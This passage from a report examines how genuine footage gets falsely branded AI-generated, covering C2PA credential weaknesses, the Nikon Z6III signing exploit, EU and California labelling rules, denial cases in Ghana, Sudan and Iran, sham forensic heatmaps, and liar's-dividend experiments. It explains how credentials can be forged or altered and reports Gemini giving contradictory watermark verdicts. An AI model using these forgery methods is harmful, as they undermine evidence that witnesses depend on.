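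Broader testing suggests that such errors are rare. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) ran SynthID checks through OpenAI's tool on 400 images, half of them real, and none of the real ones came back positive. With 200 real images, that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. It also doesn't rule out errors in Gemini's chat window, where Berg got his result.

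Even rare errors leave some people falsely accused. Berg could answer with a RAW file and a signed editing history, but a bystander whose phone doesn't sign its recordings would have little more than the video itself.

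## Missing, false and revoked content credentials

Georg Berg had a signed editing history to support his case, so people who film the police might want one too. Content credentials can help show that a recording is genuine, while most of the systems described so far can at best leave it unflagged. But uploads strip credentials, signers can put false information in them, and a manufacturer can revoke them. Files without credentials may also start to look suspicious as more genuine files carry them.

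### What a valid signature proves

When a camera signs a picture, it first computes a hash *h* of the file. The hash leaves out some stretches of bytes, known as the exclusion range, which may hold details such as the location. The camera then puts the hash into the manifest with its statements *A*, such as the camera model and the time, and signs both with a private key. Slightly simplified:

$$h = H(\text{covered bytes}), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{key}}(A, h)$$

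If a content credential's signature and hash both pass a validator's checks, someone who controlled the signing key signed its statements and nobody has changed the covered bytes since, but the statements may still be false.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found only two security claims in C2PA's specifications. They argue that a trustworthy system must meet three more goals, and that the current system meets none of the five.

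| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the credentials | Yes | Validators need not check for revoked certificates, so forgers can use stolen keys |
| Validators detect changes to the covered bytes | Yes | Same |
| Camera and validator agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validators agree with one another | No | Two approved validators can give opposite answers |
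| Validators detect any change to the file | No | An attacker can change data in the exclusion range |

The cryptography is sound, and the researchers blame how C2PA built it into the standard. Two of the weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. The exclusion range lets people remove the location from a picture after taking it. C2PA made revocation checks optional because the only method it permits, an online query about the certificate, can reveal that someone is viewing a file from a particular signer. The researchers would rather let validators download complete lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids.

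C2PA adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specifications, in January 2026, but version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA can also fairly say that it never promised to establish whether a picture is true, since C2PA (2025) limits provenance to a file's history. The researchers accept that distinction but object that promotional material has blurred it, and they advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence yet.

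### The burden on unsigned files

Most genuine recordings probably reach viewers without credentials, because the system is opt-in and, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, most uploads strip the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that its standard doesn't prevent someone from removing the manifest completely. Someone trying to discredit a bystander's recording can therefore repost a copy without the manifest and ask why it has none, without forging anything.

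The correct answer is that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved, as Jia and colleagues put it. But the more widely people use credentials, the less reassuring that answer becomes. Let π again be the share of clips that are fake, and let *a* be the share of genuine clips that reach viewers with valid credentials. If no fake carries valid camera credentials, the share of fakes among unsigned clips is

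$$U = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

Suppose 10% of clips are fake and no fakes have credentials. If 2% of genuine clips have credentials, 10.2% of unsigned clips are fake, so a missing credential is almost no evidence that a clip is fake. If half of genuine clips have credentials, 18% of unsigned clips are fake, and if 90% do, 53% are. A bystander's genuine unsigned video is the same file in all three cases, but in the last one a viewer who knows only these averages should think it more likely fake than genuine.

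Average adoption rates are misleading here, though, because some groups adopt credentials much faster than others. If news agencies sign nearly everything and bystanders almost nothing, a missing credential is a good reason to distrust a clip attributed to an agency but hardly any reason to distrust a bystander's. Viewers who see a badge on some videos but not others may not take this difference into account.

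### False statements under a valid signature

A small AI edit to a real photograph produces an accurate manifest that people misread. A signer can also lie by copying the bystander's video and attaching a manifest which states that an AI generator made the video. The validator would confirm that nobody had altered the statement.

The attacker's main difficulty is getting a signature that validators trust. Cameras and editing programs usually write the statements themselves, so he would need a careless company on the validators' list of trusted signers, a product he could trick, or a stolen key. A stolen key could remain useful even after its owner revoked it.

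Changing the details of an honest record may be easier. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone stores the location in the exclusion range, so the signature remained valid, and a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location. Someone could do this to a photograph of the beating, then cite the "verified" record as proof that the photographer was in another city. The researchers also replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image. The signed data does not refer to that timestamp, so the checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes credentials, displayed the altered date.

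Attackers can also exploit disagreement between validators. The researchers found that validators can give users conflicting results for the same file, including on whether AI generated it, so a person who wants to discredit a video can publish whichever result suits him.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera, the company's first product to support C2PA. Nikon aimed the service, a public beta, mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

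PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way around the feature within days. The camera's multiple-exposure mode can merge a new shot with an earlier picture from the memory card. Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled credentials on only one. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" The enabled camera then merged this picture with a black frame and signed the result, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker accepted. Horshack hadn't broken any encryption, because the camera signed its own output without checking where the picture inside it came from.

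Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. This time he fed the image data directly into the camera instead of photographing a screen.

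Nikon then emailed everyone who had registered for the service to announce that it would invalidate all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension. In the email, which Nikon Rumors reproduces in *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Nikon added that the credentials on images signed with those certificates "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025.

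Neither step immediately affected the forgeries. The suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. The revocation worked only if validators checked for it, and most did not by default. When Horshack forced the check for revocation, his fakes failed, and he asked the developers of a widely used validation tool to make the check the default. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither tool's report mentioned the revocation.

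Honest photographers also lost their credentials. On a photography forum, Jman13 reported in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* that credentials had begun to work on every picture taken after 1:26 that afternoon. Nothing suggests that these pictures were forged, but Nikon's email withdrew their credentials along with the pug's. Revoking a certificate affects every picture signed with it, whether authentic or forged. Nikon also couldn't keep trusting signatures from before a certain date, because the flaw had existed since the launch. A validator that checks for revocation should reject both kinds of picture, while one that ignores it accepts both.

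An authentic photograph is still authentic after its credential is revoked, and should be treated like one that nobody signed. In practice it may be worse off, because a viewer who sees "invalid" could easily think that somebody has tampered with it. If a Z6III owner had photographed a police beating in the first week of September 2025, the officers' lawyer could quote Nikon's email to challenge the picture. The photographer would have to rely on the original file, the frames before and after it, and testimony.

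Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and revoking the certificates does seem better than leaving forgeries valid. The service has been slow to return, however. Nikon released new Z6III firmware in October 2026, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lenses and exposure, not credentials. On 2 December, Stout wrote in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that the service had yet to return.

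Credentials can also lapse even when the camera has worked properly. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a signed image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Evidence of police violence may have to last longer than that before a court sees it.

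### The labelling duties of 2026

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on marking synthetic media. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The Act also requires clear labels on deepfakes.

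These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, which now covers old and new systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and that a voluntary code of practice calls for providers to use several layers of marking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the technical standards were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

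Marking fakes, unlike signing genuine files, requires nothing of the bystander. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and 90 of the fakes carry a readable AI mark. Only 10 of the 910 unmarked clips are then fake, or about 1%. But people who make fakes to deceive can choose software that adds no mark, and platforms don't reliably show existing marks. The more viewers trust the marks, the more an attacker gains by putting a false one on genuine footage. Companies can be punished under Article 50 for leaving synthetic output unmarked, but the article doesn't address wrong marks on real recordings, so a company unsure whether an edit was substantial has good reason to mark the file anyway.

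California's AI Transparency Act covers more of the chain. A 2025 amendment moved the start date for large AI providers to 2 August 2026. Their duties include embedding hidden disclosures in AI-generated media and offering a free tool to check for them. From January 2027, large platforms must show users provenance data and, as far as technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer users the option of embedding provenance data when they record. If platforms comply, fewer genuine credentials should disappear on upload. That would also raise *a* in the formula above, and so increase suspicion of files from older phones or from places where such laws don't apply.

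### Witnesses who can't or won't sign

Camera makers have mostly offered signing to news organisations first. Sony has worked with them since 2023, and Canon launched a system for them in May 2026. Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, for $24.99 a year plus the price of a compatible camera. According to Stout, the service's shareable reports can also use depth data to show that the camera recorded a three-dimensional scene and not a screen. But the service for individuals covers only still images, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page, and video checks remain limited to news organisations. So a bystander who had filmed the beating on one of these cameras still couldn't get a report for her video.

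The cost may matter less as ordinary phones begin to sign what they record. The fear of being identified is harder to remove. Credentials can omit names and identify only the device. But Nikon could email each registered user of its service, so a manufacturer may know who holds its certificates, and the authorities could ask for that information.

C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists possible harms, including the misuse of stored manifests to track content and restrict political speech. It also mentions laws that force journalists to register their identity. The safeguards it lists include C2PA's open, opt-in design and features that protect personal information.

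Removing content credentials protects a frightened witness only if viewers don't distrust her video for lacking them. Someone who films the police in a country where that is dangerous may have good reason to remove the credentials before posting, but a validator will then return the same result for her video as for an unmarked fake. A news agency photographer with a signed picture and an employer willing to vouch for it doesn't have to choose between being believed and staying anonymous.

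## Claims that real footage is AI, and fake forensic analysis

People can try to discredit genuine footage just by claiming that AI made it, without changing the file or getting a platform to mislabel it. Some go further and circulate an obvious fake of the same scene to make the real footage look suspect too, or publish coloured maps and measurements that look like forensic analysis. The best-documented cases come from politics and war, where many viewers already hope that the footage isn't real.

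### Bare denials

On 1 September 2025 a video spread online in which someone drops a black bag, and later something long and white, from an upper window of the White House. Bennett (2025) reports in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* that an official told TIME the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Hours later President Donald Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated", saying that the windows don't open.

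Newsday (2025) quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that the shadows, including the bag's, were physically consistent and that the flags waved naturally. He also found no watermark, though the absence of one proves little. The official's explanation is better evidence than the visual analysis because the White House can find out who was in its own rooms. The White House didn't respond to a question about the contradiction.

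Trump may have believed what he said, since he gave a reason and Michelle Obama had also said in 2015 that the windows don't open. But in the same exchange he described how he could use AI as an excuse: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's vice-presidential candidate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return the excavators it had seized. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has devastated forests and rivers. Although Prempeh knew what he had said, his campaign team quickly dismissed the video as doctored, but journalists soon found recordings from several angles with the same words (Agunwa and Cobbinah 2025). The broadcaster GHOne also asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed,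 and got two different answers.

Journalists then sent the footage to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts run by WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. Four teams examined it and none found AI manipulation. The campaign didn't respond to the findings.

The experts argued partly that AI could not yet generate a whole person from several angles with lips, sound and hands synchronised. This argument weakens as AI improves. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe newer video models that produce long, coherent scenes with synchronised speech. Agreement between recordings by different people should remain useful evidence for longer, provided that different people really made them.

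Ghanaian news outlets had begun to stamp "FAKE NEWS" on forged graphics that carried their logos. Politicians and their supporters then put the same stamp on any unfavourable graphic, true or not. GHOne responded by adding audio clips to its graphics so that people could hear the politicians themselves.

The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tried a similar defence in July 2023, after someone leaked a recording in which he and two others made damaging remarks about Sudan's 2018 revolution and leading politicians. He said that opponents had used AI and publicly available samples of the speakers' voices to fake the recording. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, reports that it was authentic and analyses 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. About 91% of these comments expressed distrust of his statement, and two expressed trust. Some commenters argued that AI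 couldn't produce such overlapping voices, and others said he wasn't important enough to fake.

Ardol's apparent complete failure may not extend to the general public, because people who comment under a politician's post aren't representative of it. Experiments measure persuasion better. Mohamed also coded comments on an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, which an Israeli news presenter had posted as real. About 82% distrusted that post, mostly because of who had posted it or what he said in the caption, and only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. The commenters were right both times, but many judged the person who posted the recording instead of the recording itself, which would mislead them if someone they disliked posted a genuine one.

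On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted an aerial photograph of freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026).

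In another false debunking, an Indian lawyer claimed that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. More than 600,000 people viewed his post. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, responded by matching the graves to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. It also found the picture on the Reuters website, but Reuters credited it to an Iranian government department, so the location is the stronger evidence.

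Proving the photograph authentic doesn't prove the official death toll. Eikdar (2026), in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, accepts that the pictures of the graves don't look AI-generated but notes that they show far fewer than a hundred graves. The burial site was still being prepared, which may explain the low number. The number still raises a fair question about Iran's figures, but calling the photograph AI-generated doesn't help answer it.

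### Fakes that discredit the real scene

Whoever altered a photograph from Gaza in April 2024 seems to have wanted viewers to recognize it as fake. According to Tahaqaq's *Israeli accounts share the image of a manipulated victim*, the photographer Mahmoud Shalha took the original on 1 April at al-Shifa hospital, after Israeli troops ended a two-week siege. It showed a wounded man in a wheelchair, and the altered version gave him a third leg.

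People shared a photo of an injured Gazan man who appeared to have three legs as proof that Palestinians were inventing their injuries, because extra limbs were a familiar flaw in AI pictures. *Viral photo of injured 'three-legged' Gazan man is edited* (Shah, 2024) quotes a post claiming that "Hamas and its propagandists" had generated such images with AI. Shah found the same man in an Al Jazeera video, with two legs.

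Accounts differ on how somebody added the leg. Shah says that they used digital editing tools and that AI didn't generate the picture, whereas Alimardani and Rigot say that unknown people manipulated it with AI. The attack works either way, because anyone with an ordinary image editor can imitate an AI mistake. It also makes the usual debunking less useful, because a fact-checker who calls the picture fake is repeating what the attacker wanted people to think. The fact-check helps the wounded man only if it includes the original.

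A fake image can be used to discredit real evidence, even if its maker didn't intend that. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) concerns the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January. A widely shared image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated, and government supporters then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue. France 24 verified several videos from the morgue, which helped confirm the scene in the photograph.

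Another AI image of the January killings appeared in April, when the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted a picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran. Fact-checkers exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that it gave the Iranian government a fake it could use to dismiss all documentation of the killings. They don't cite an official who used it that way, but the morgue case shows that the danger is real.

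There was also an AI-generated picture of the Minab burials, which Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced to an account that said it had shared the image symbolically. Someone who meant to mourn the children could therefore have made it easier to deny their deaths. Well-meant enhancement of real photographs carries a similar risk. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes people using AI to improve photographs of real prisoners until the photographs look manufactured, then showing them beside images of invented women. Some of the prisoners face the death penalty, and their supporters now have to prove that the prisoners exist.

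### Heatmaps of Niloofar Square

On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari, a photojournalist working for a state-affiliated Iranian news outlet, photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Newspapers including The Guardian later published the pictures. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated images" and posted supposed heatmaps of them, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT.

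A forensic heatmap colours each part of a picture according to how suspicious a program rates it. The technique suits pictures in which someone has altered one area. If a forger pastes a man into a street scene, his outline may show up because the noise or compression there differs from the rest. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed the images for anlen and Alimardani, said programs that check for AI generation usually judge a picture as a whole. He also said these heatmaps picked out nothing meaningful.

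İlke Demir, who founded a company that works on the origins of media, thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale. If she is right, the colours didn't measure anything in Kouchari's photographs. The user may have known that, or he may have asked a chatbot for a heatmap and believed that the picture it gave him was a real one.

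Kouchari replied on Instagram the next day with the original and edited versions side by side. The young man, the elderly man and the girl in pyjamas were in the same positions in both, but the edited version was heavily processed, which would explain why the published pictures looked artificial to some people. He wrote that even raw photographs and "hundreds of other proofs" wouldn't convince his accusers, and later deleted the post.

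There was already better evidence than the first photographer's files. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in view. Anyone faking both sets would have had to make the invented scene consistent from both positions. Few other witnesses could add their own recordings, because the authorities had cut Iran's internet connections to about 1% of normal.

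Vakili's pictures aren't fully independent of Kouchari's, though, because both came through the agencies Parspix and Abaca. In early March news organisations discovered that Abaca had also distributed AI-generated pictures from another Iranian supplier, SalamPix. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, report that the largest Dutch news agency removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs, and that their own employer, the German broadcaster DW, had published SalamPix images. One of the fakes supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike in Tehran. A reader who knew this had good reason to question a picture credited to Abaca, but the heatmaps were no help in resolving those doubts.

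### Error level analysis on a screenshot

The New York Times faced a similar accusation over a photograph of crowds in Tehran's Enghelab Square on 9 March, after Iran announced that Mojtaba Khamenei would be its new supreme leader. An X account named the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called the picture "manufactured" and posted an error level analysis as evidence. The thread had more than 600,000 views.

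Error level analysis is a real technique. The JPEG format saves space by dividing a picture into small blocks and rounding off fine detail in each one. To run the analysis, a program saves the picture again at a chosen quality *q* and measures how much each pixel changes:

$$E = \lvert x - J_q(x) \rvert$$

Here *x* is the picture and *J<sub>q</sub>*(*x*) is the same picture after the new save. An object pasted in from a file with a different compression history may change by a different amount and stand out. But edges and fine texture also change more than smooth areas, so an untouched photograph produces bright and dark regions. A genuine photograph of a dense crowd beside the smooth surfaces around a fountain should look uneven.

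The journalist Craig Silverman documented that the institute had run the analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons and text. Instagram compresses pictures on upload, and a screenshot redraws the result at the screen's resolution and saves it as a new file. This removes most of the traces that the technique looks for, and the artefacts that remain come from Instagram and the phone. Demir told anlen and Alimardani that such artefacts have no bearing on whether the original is authentic.

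Even with the original file, error level analysis could not have shown that AI made the picture. It looks for areas whose compression history differs from the rest. An AI generator can produce a whole picture at once, so the result may look uniform, while a real photo with a brightened corner may not. The analysis can still point an investigator to a part of the picture worth examining.

The institute also published a "normal map" of the screenshot. In 3D graphics, a normal map records which way each point on a surface faces, so that software can calculate how light falls on it. Software can derive one from any flat photograph by treating brightness as height, which turns a white flag into a bump and a dark coat into a hollow. The result is the same sort of coloured relief whether the picture is genuine or synthetic. Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay".

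Some of the institute's arguments didn't depend on these tools. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists a claim that the flags were spread suspiciously evenly, as if copied and pasted. Copying should leave near-identical patches that can be shown side by side, which would be much stronger evidence than even spacing. Other accounts claimed that the photograph dated from 2020, which contradicts the accusation of AI, since a picture from 2020 would presumably be a real photograph.

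The Times named its photographer, Arash Khamooshi, and the date, and said that the institute had "dishonestly" relied on a reposted copy. By the time the newspaper responded, according to anlen and Alimardani, the belief that the picture was AI-generated had already taken hold in Iranian diaspora communities. Nobody has shown that the institute knew its method was wrong, and incompetence would have produced the same charts. The charts look scientific at a glance, and a reader needs a few minutes and some knowledge of file formats to understand why they are meaningless.

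### Real tools, wrong conclusions

People can misread the result of a tool that works properly. Al-Monitor (2026) published an AFP report about a picture of a pilot, from around the time Kuwait mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand, and the file contained Google's SynthID watermark. Both findings were correct, and either could have persuaded a careful viewer that the event never happened.

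AFP then found an earlier copy on Telegram that was identical except that it was blurry. A video showed the same scene, and satellite images confirmed the location. Someone had probably used Google's AI to sharpen the blurry photograph, and the software had invented the missing detail.

A chatbot that reports a decoder's result can add its own mistakes. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (The Intercept, 2026) describes how reporters used Gemini to check the White House's altered picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong. Gemini first answered that the picture carried Google's SynthID watermark. When the reporters asked again a few hours later, it called the same image "an authentic photograph" without mentioning SynthID, although they had asked for it by name. Less than an hour after that, Gemini reported that SynthID had found no sign of Google AI.

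The White House didn't dispute that it had doctored the picture, so the second answer was false. The other two don't settle whether the picture carried the watermark at all. Google couldn't reproduce the first answer and never explained why the answers differed. Anyone can publish whichever answer suits them, as with validators that disagree about content credentials.

Schenk found that Gemini carried one result over to other files in the same chat, a fault that could have made genuine footage look fake without anyone intending it. Whenever he uploaded an AI-generated robot first, Gemini also reported a watermark in a real photograph or video of himself. A fact-checker whose batch of protest clips began with a fake could have wrongly labelled every genuine clip after it as AI-generated. The same fault doesn't seem to explain The Intercept's results, because in the first test Gemini gave different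 answers about files it had received together.

Ordinary editing can also make AI detectors flag real footage. Wojciak and anlen describe a video from Georgia presented as evidence in a case against protesters. A detector flagged it as AI-manipulated because parts were blurred and a detail was circled in red. Experts had to explain that these were normal annotations. If the bystander circled an officer's badge number, a detector might flag her video too, and the officer's lawyer could quote the score in court without mentioning the circle.

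### Liars and sincere doubters

Ardol and Opoku Prempeh could hardly have been mistaken about their own words, so it is reasonable to treat their denials as lies unless they had forgotten. Poynter (2026) sums up the pattern as "deny, invoke AI, move on". Such a denial can be useful without convincing everyone, since a politician may only want the questions to stop.

People who didn't witness an event have less evidence about it and may sincerely mistake real footage for AI. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, had died, and that AI had produced all later evidence that he was alive. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, in which 52.6% of 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour believed it was real. The rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

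Mohamed calls this a "perceived deepfake" and separates it from the liar's dividend, because the audience itself rejects the material. Some people wanted Hemedti dead as a punishment, and others hoped that his death would end the war. The distinction is useful, but the Hemedti story involved both, since partisans supplied the excuse and people who wished the story were true spread it further. Hemedti couldn't easily refute it, because people would call any new video fake too.

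WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2026) reports that many people online dismissed a viral video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a coffee shop as a deepfake, although there was no evidence of manipulation and there were signs that it was authentic. WITNESS discusses this alongside the Ghanaian case, but it doesn't identify anyone who started the claim about Netanyahu or knew it was false. Unless such a person is identified, it is better to treat most of the doubters as confused or hostile than as liars.

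People with no power can also be accused of being fake. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on Bluesky claimed he was AI-generated. They cited the garbled English on his embroidered blanket. AI images often contain nonsense text, but so do many cheap textiles. Alimardani and Rigot write that he spent hours defending his existence.

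Recent fakes give people a better reason to doubt real footage. Days after the White House posted the altered picture of Levy Armstrong's arrest in Minneapolis, a real video surfaced of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in the same city. It showed an earlier encounter with federal agents, and according to Poynter many replies insisted that it was AI. After the hoax photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell, people also doubted a later photograph of him that seems to have been real. In *We Now Require Expert Testimony to Believe a Photo*, ethicore complains that it took a professor and a doctoral student, among others, to reassure them. Their evidence included the reflection of a window in his wife's eyes.

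Some people who wrongly call a video AI-generated are right to distrust it. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Many people called it AI-generated, but Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider it propaganda, because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed an aid operation at whose sites people had been killed. Critics could have made that argument about a genuine video, but by calling it AI-generated they gave the foundation an accusation it could easily disprove.

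### The one-third figure

The best-known figure comes from WITNESS, which told the Oversight Board that about a third of the cases sent to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force involve authentic media that "political actors or confused audiences" had falsely labelled as AI. Agunwa and Cobbinah had given a similar figure a year earlier, but for 2024 alone, and they blamed only politicians. The newer wording is more cautious and probably fairer, given cases like Netanyahu's. Neither text gives the number of cases or says how many involved a deliberate lie, so the figure doesn't show that a third of the cases are examples of the liar's dividend.

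It also can't be used to estimate how much of the media that people call AI is genuine. WITNESS set up the force in March 2023 for people such as journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders, who send in files they can't settle themselves. Wojciak and anlen say it is far harder to build a positive case for authenticity than to find signs of AI, so genuine files may be overrepresented.

Suppose fact-checkers review 1,000 disputed files, of which 900 are fake and 100 are genuine. They refer 90 of the fakes to experts and settle the rest themselves, but they need help with 45 of the genuine files. The experts then receive 135 cases, a third of which are genuine, compared with a tenth of all the disputed files.

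Other cases never reach the experts. A politician's denial attracts reporters who know which experts to ask for help. If a few hundred strangers wrote "it's AI" under the bystander's video, she would need a journalist or a human rights group to take an interest before anyone at WITNESS heard of it. Wojciak and anlen write that false accusations against authentic media are rising even faster than AI manipulation, which fits the Iranian cases, but they give no counts.

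## Experiments on whether false claims of fakery work

Cases like those in Ghana and Sudan can't show how much a claim of fakery helps the accused, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted without it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving similar groups of people the same genuine material, varying what the accused person says about it, and comparing the groups' opinions afterwards. So far they have mostly tested claims by politicians, not police officers, and their results differ on whether such claims work against video.

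### Scandals in writing and on video

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report five experiments with 15,287 American adults. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, though they later changed some of the analyses. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 3,467 watched the remarks in a clip of about ten seconds, and the other 11,820 read a transcript of the clip.

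Most participants then saw a reply that the researchers had written for the politician. Some replies used "informational uncertainty", suggesting that there is so much false information that people can't be sure what to believe. Others used "oppositional rallying", blaming the politician's opponents and appealing to supporters. In four of the five experiments, a control group saw no reply, as if the politician had kept silent.

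| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | Scandal shown as | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Both claims with silence |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Both claims with silence, plus a fact-check |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty claim, plain denial and apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Both claims with silence |
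| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Both claims with silence |

Both claims raised support for the politician when used against written reports. Participants indicated their support by responding to statements such as "I would vote for the politician". Across the text experiments, the uncertainty claim raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying claim raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In Study 1, about 44% of people who saw no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. The rallying claim helped most within the politician's own party, but it also raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among people from the other party.

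Only one of four tests against video found a gain in support. Neither claim had a significant effect in Study 1. In Study 4, the rallying claim raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while the uncertainty claim again had no measurable effect. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the change, including that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, and that Study 4 took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. They suggest in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that such claims may become more effective as awareness grows. Their fieldwork ended in November 2022, and tools for making fakes have since become much easier to use.

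The failed tests don't rule out a small effect. Study 1 had only about 420 people in each video group, so its margin of error was roughly ±0.14 standard deviations and it could easily have missed a gain of 0.1. The politician's reply also differed between versions. He called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, but he only had to call the text story false.

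Denials worked better against text than against video, which could still matter to the bystander. If false reports get her clip taken down, most people will learn about the beating from written accounts. None of the five experiments tested a denial combined with the removal of a video.

Study 3 tested whether the politician needs to mention misinformation at all. The uncertainty claim beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, while a plain denial did not significantly beat an apology. But the claim's lead over the plain denial was only 0.06, small enough to be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars today may gain little more than liars did in the past. Alternatively, hearing so much about fakes may have made people more receptive to plain denials too.

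It is also unclear whether these claims work by changing what people believe. In Study 5, 44% of people who saw no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant change in belief, but they used a vaguer question. Some people may support a politician who fights back without believing the excuse.

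### Two politicians who sounded drunk

Grohmann, Halle and Appel got a much stronger result with video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their words, either the Republican Dade Phelan of Texas or the Democrat Robin Comey of Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read a reply that either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

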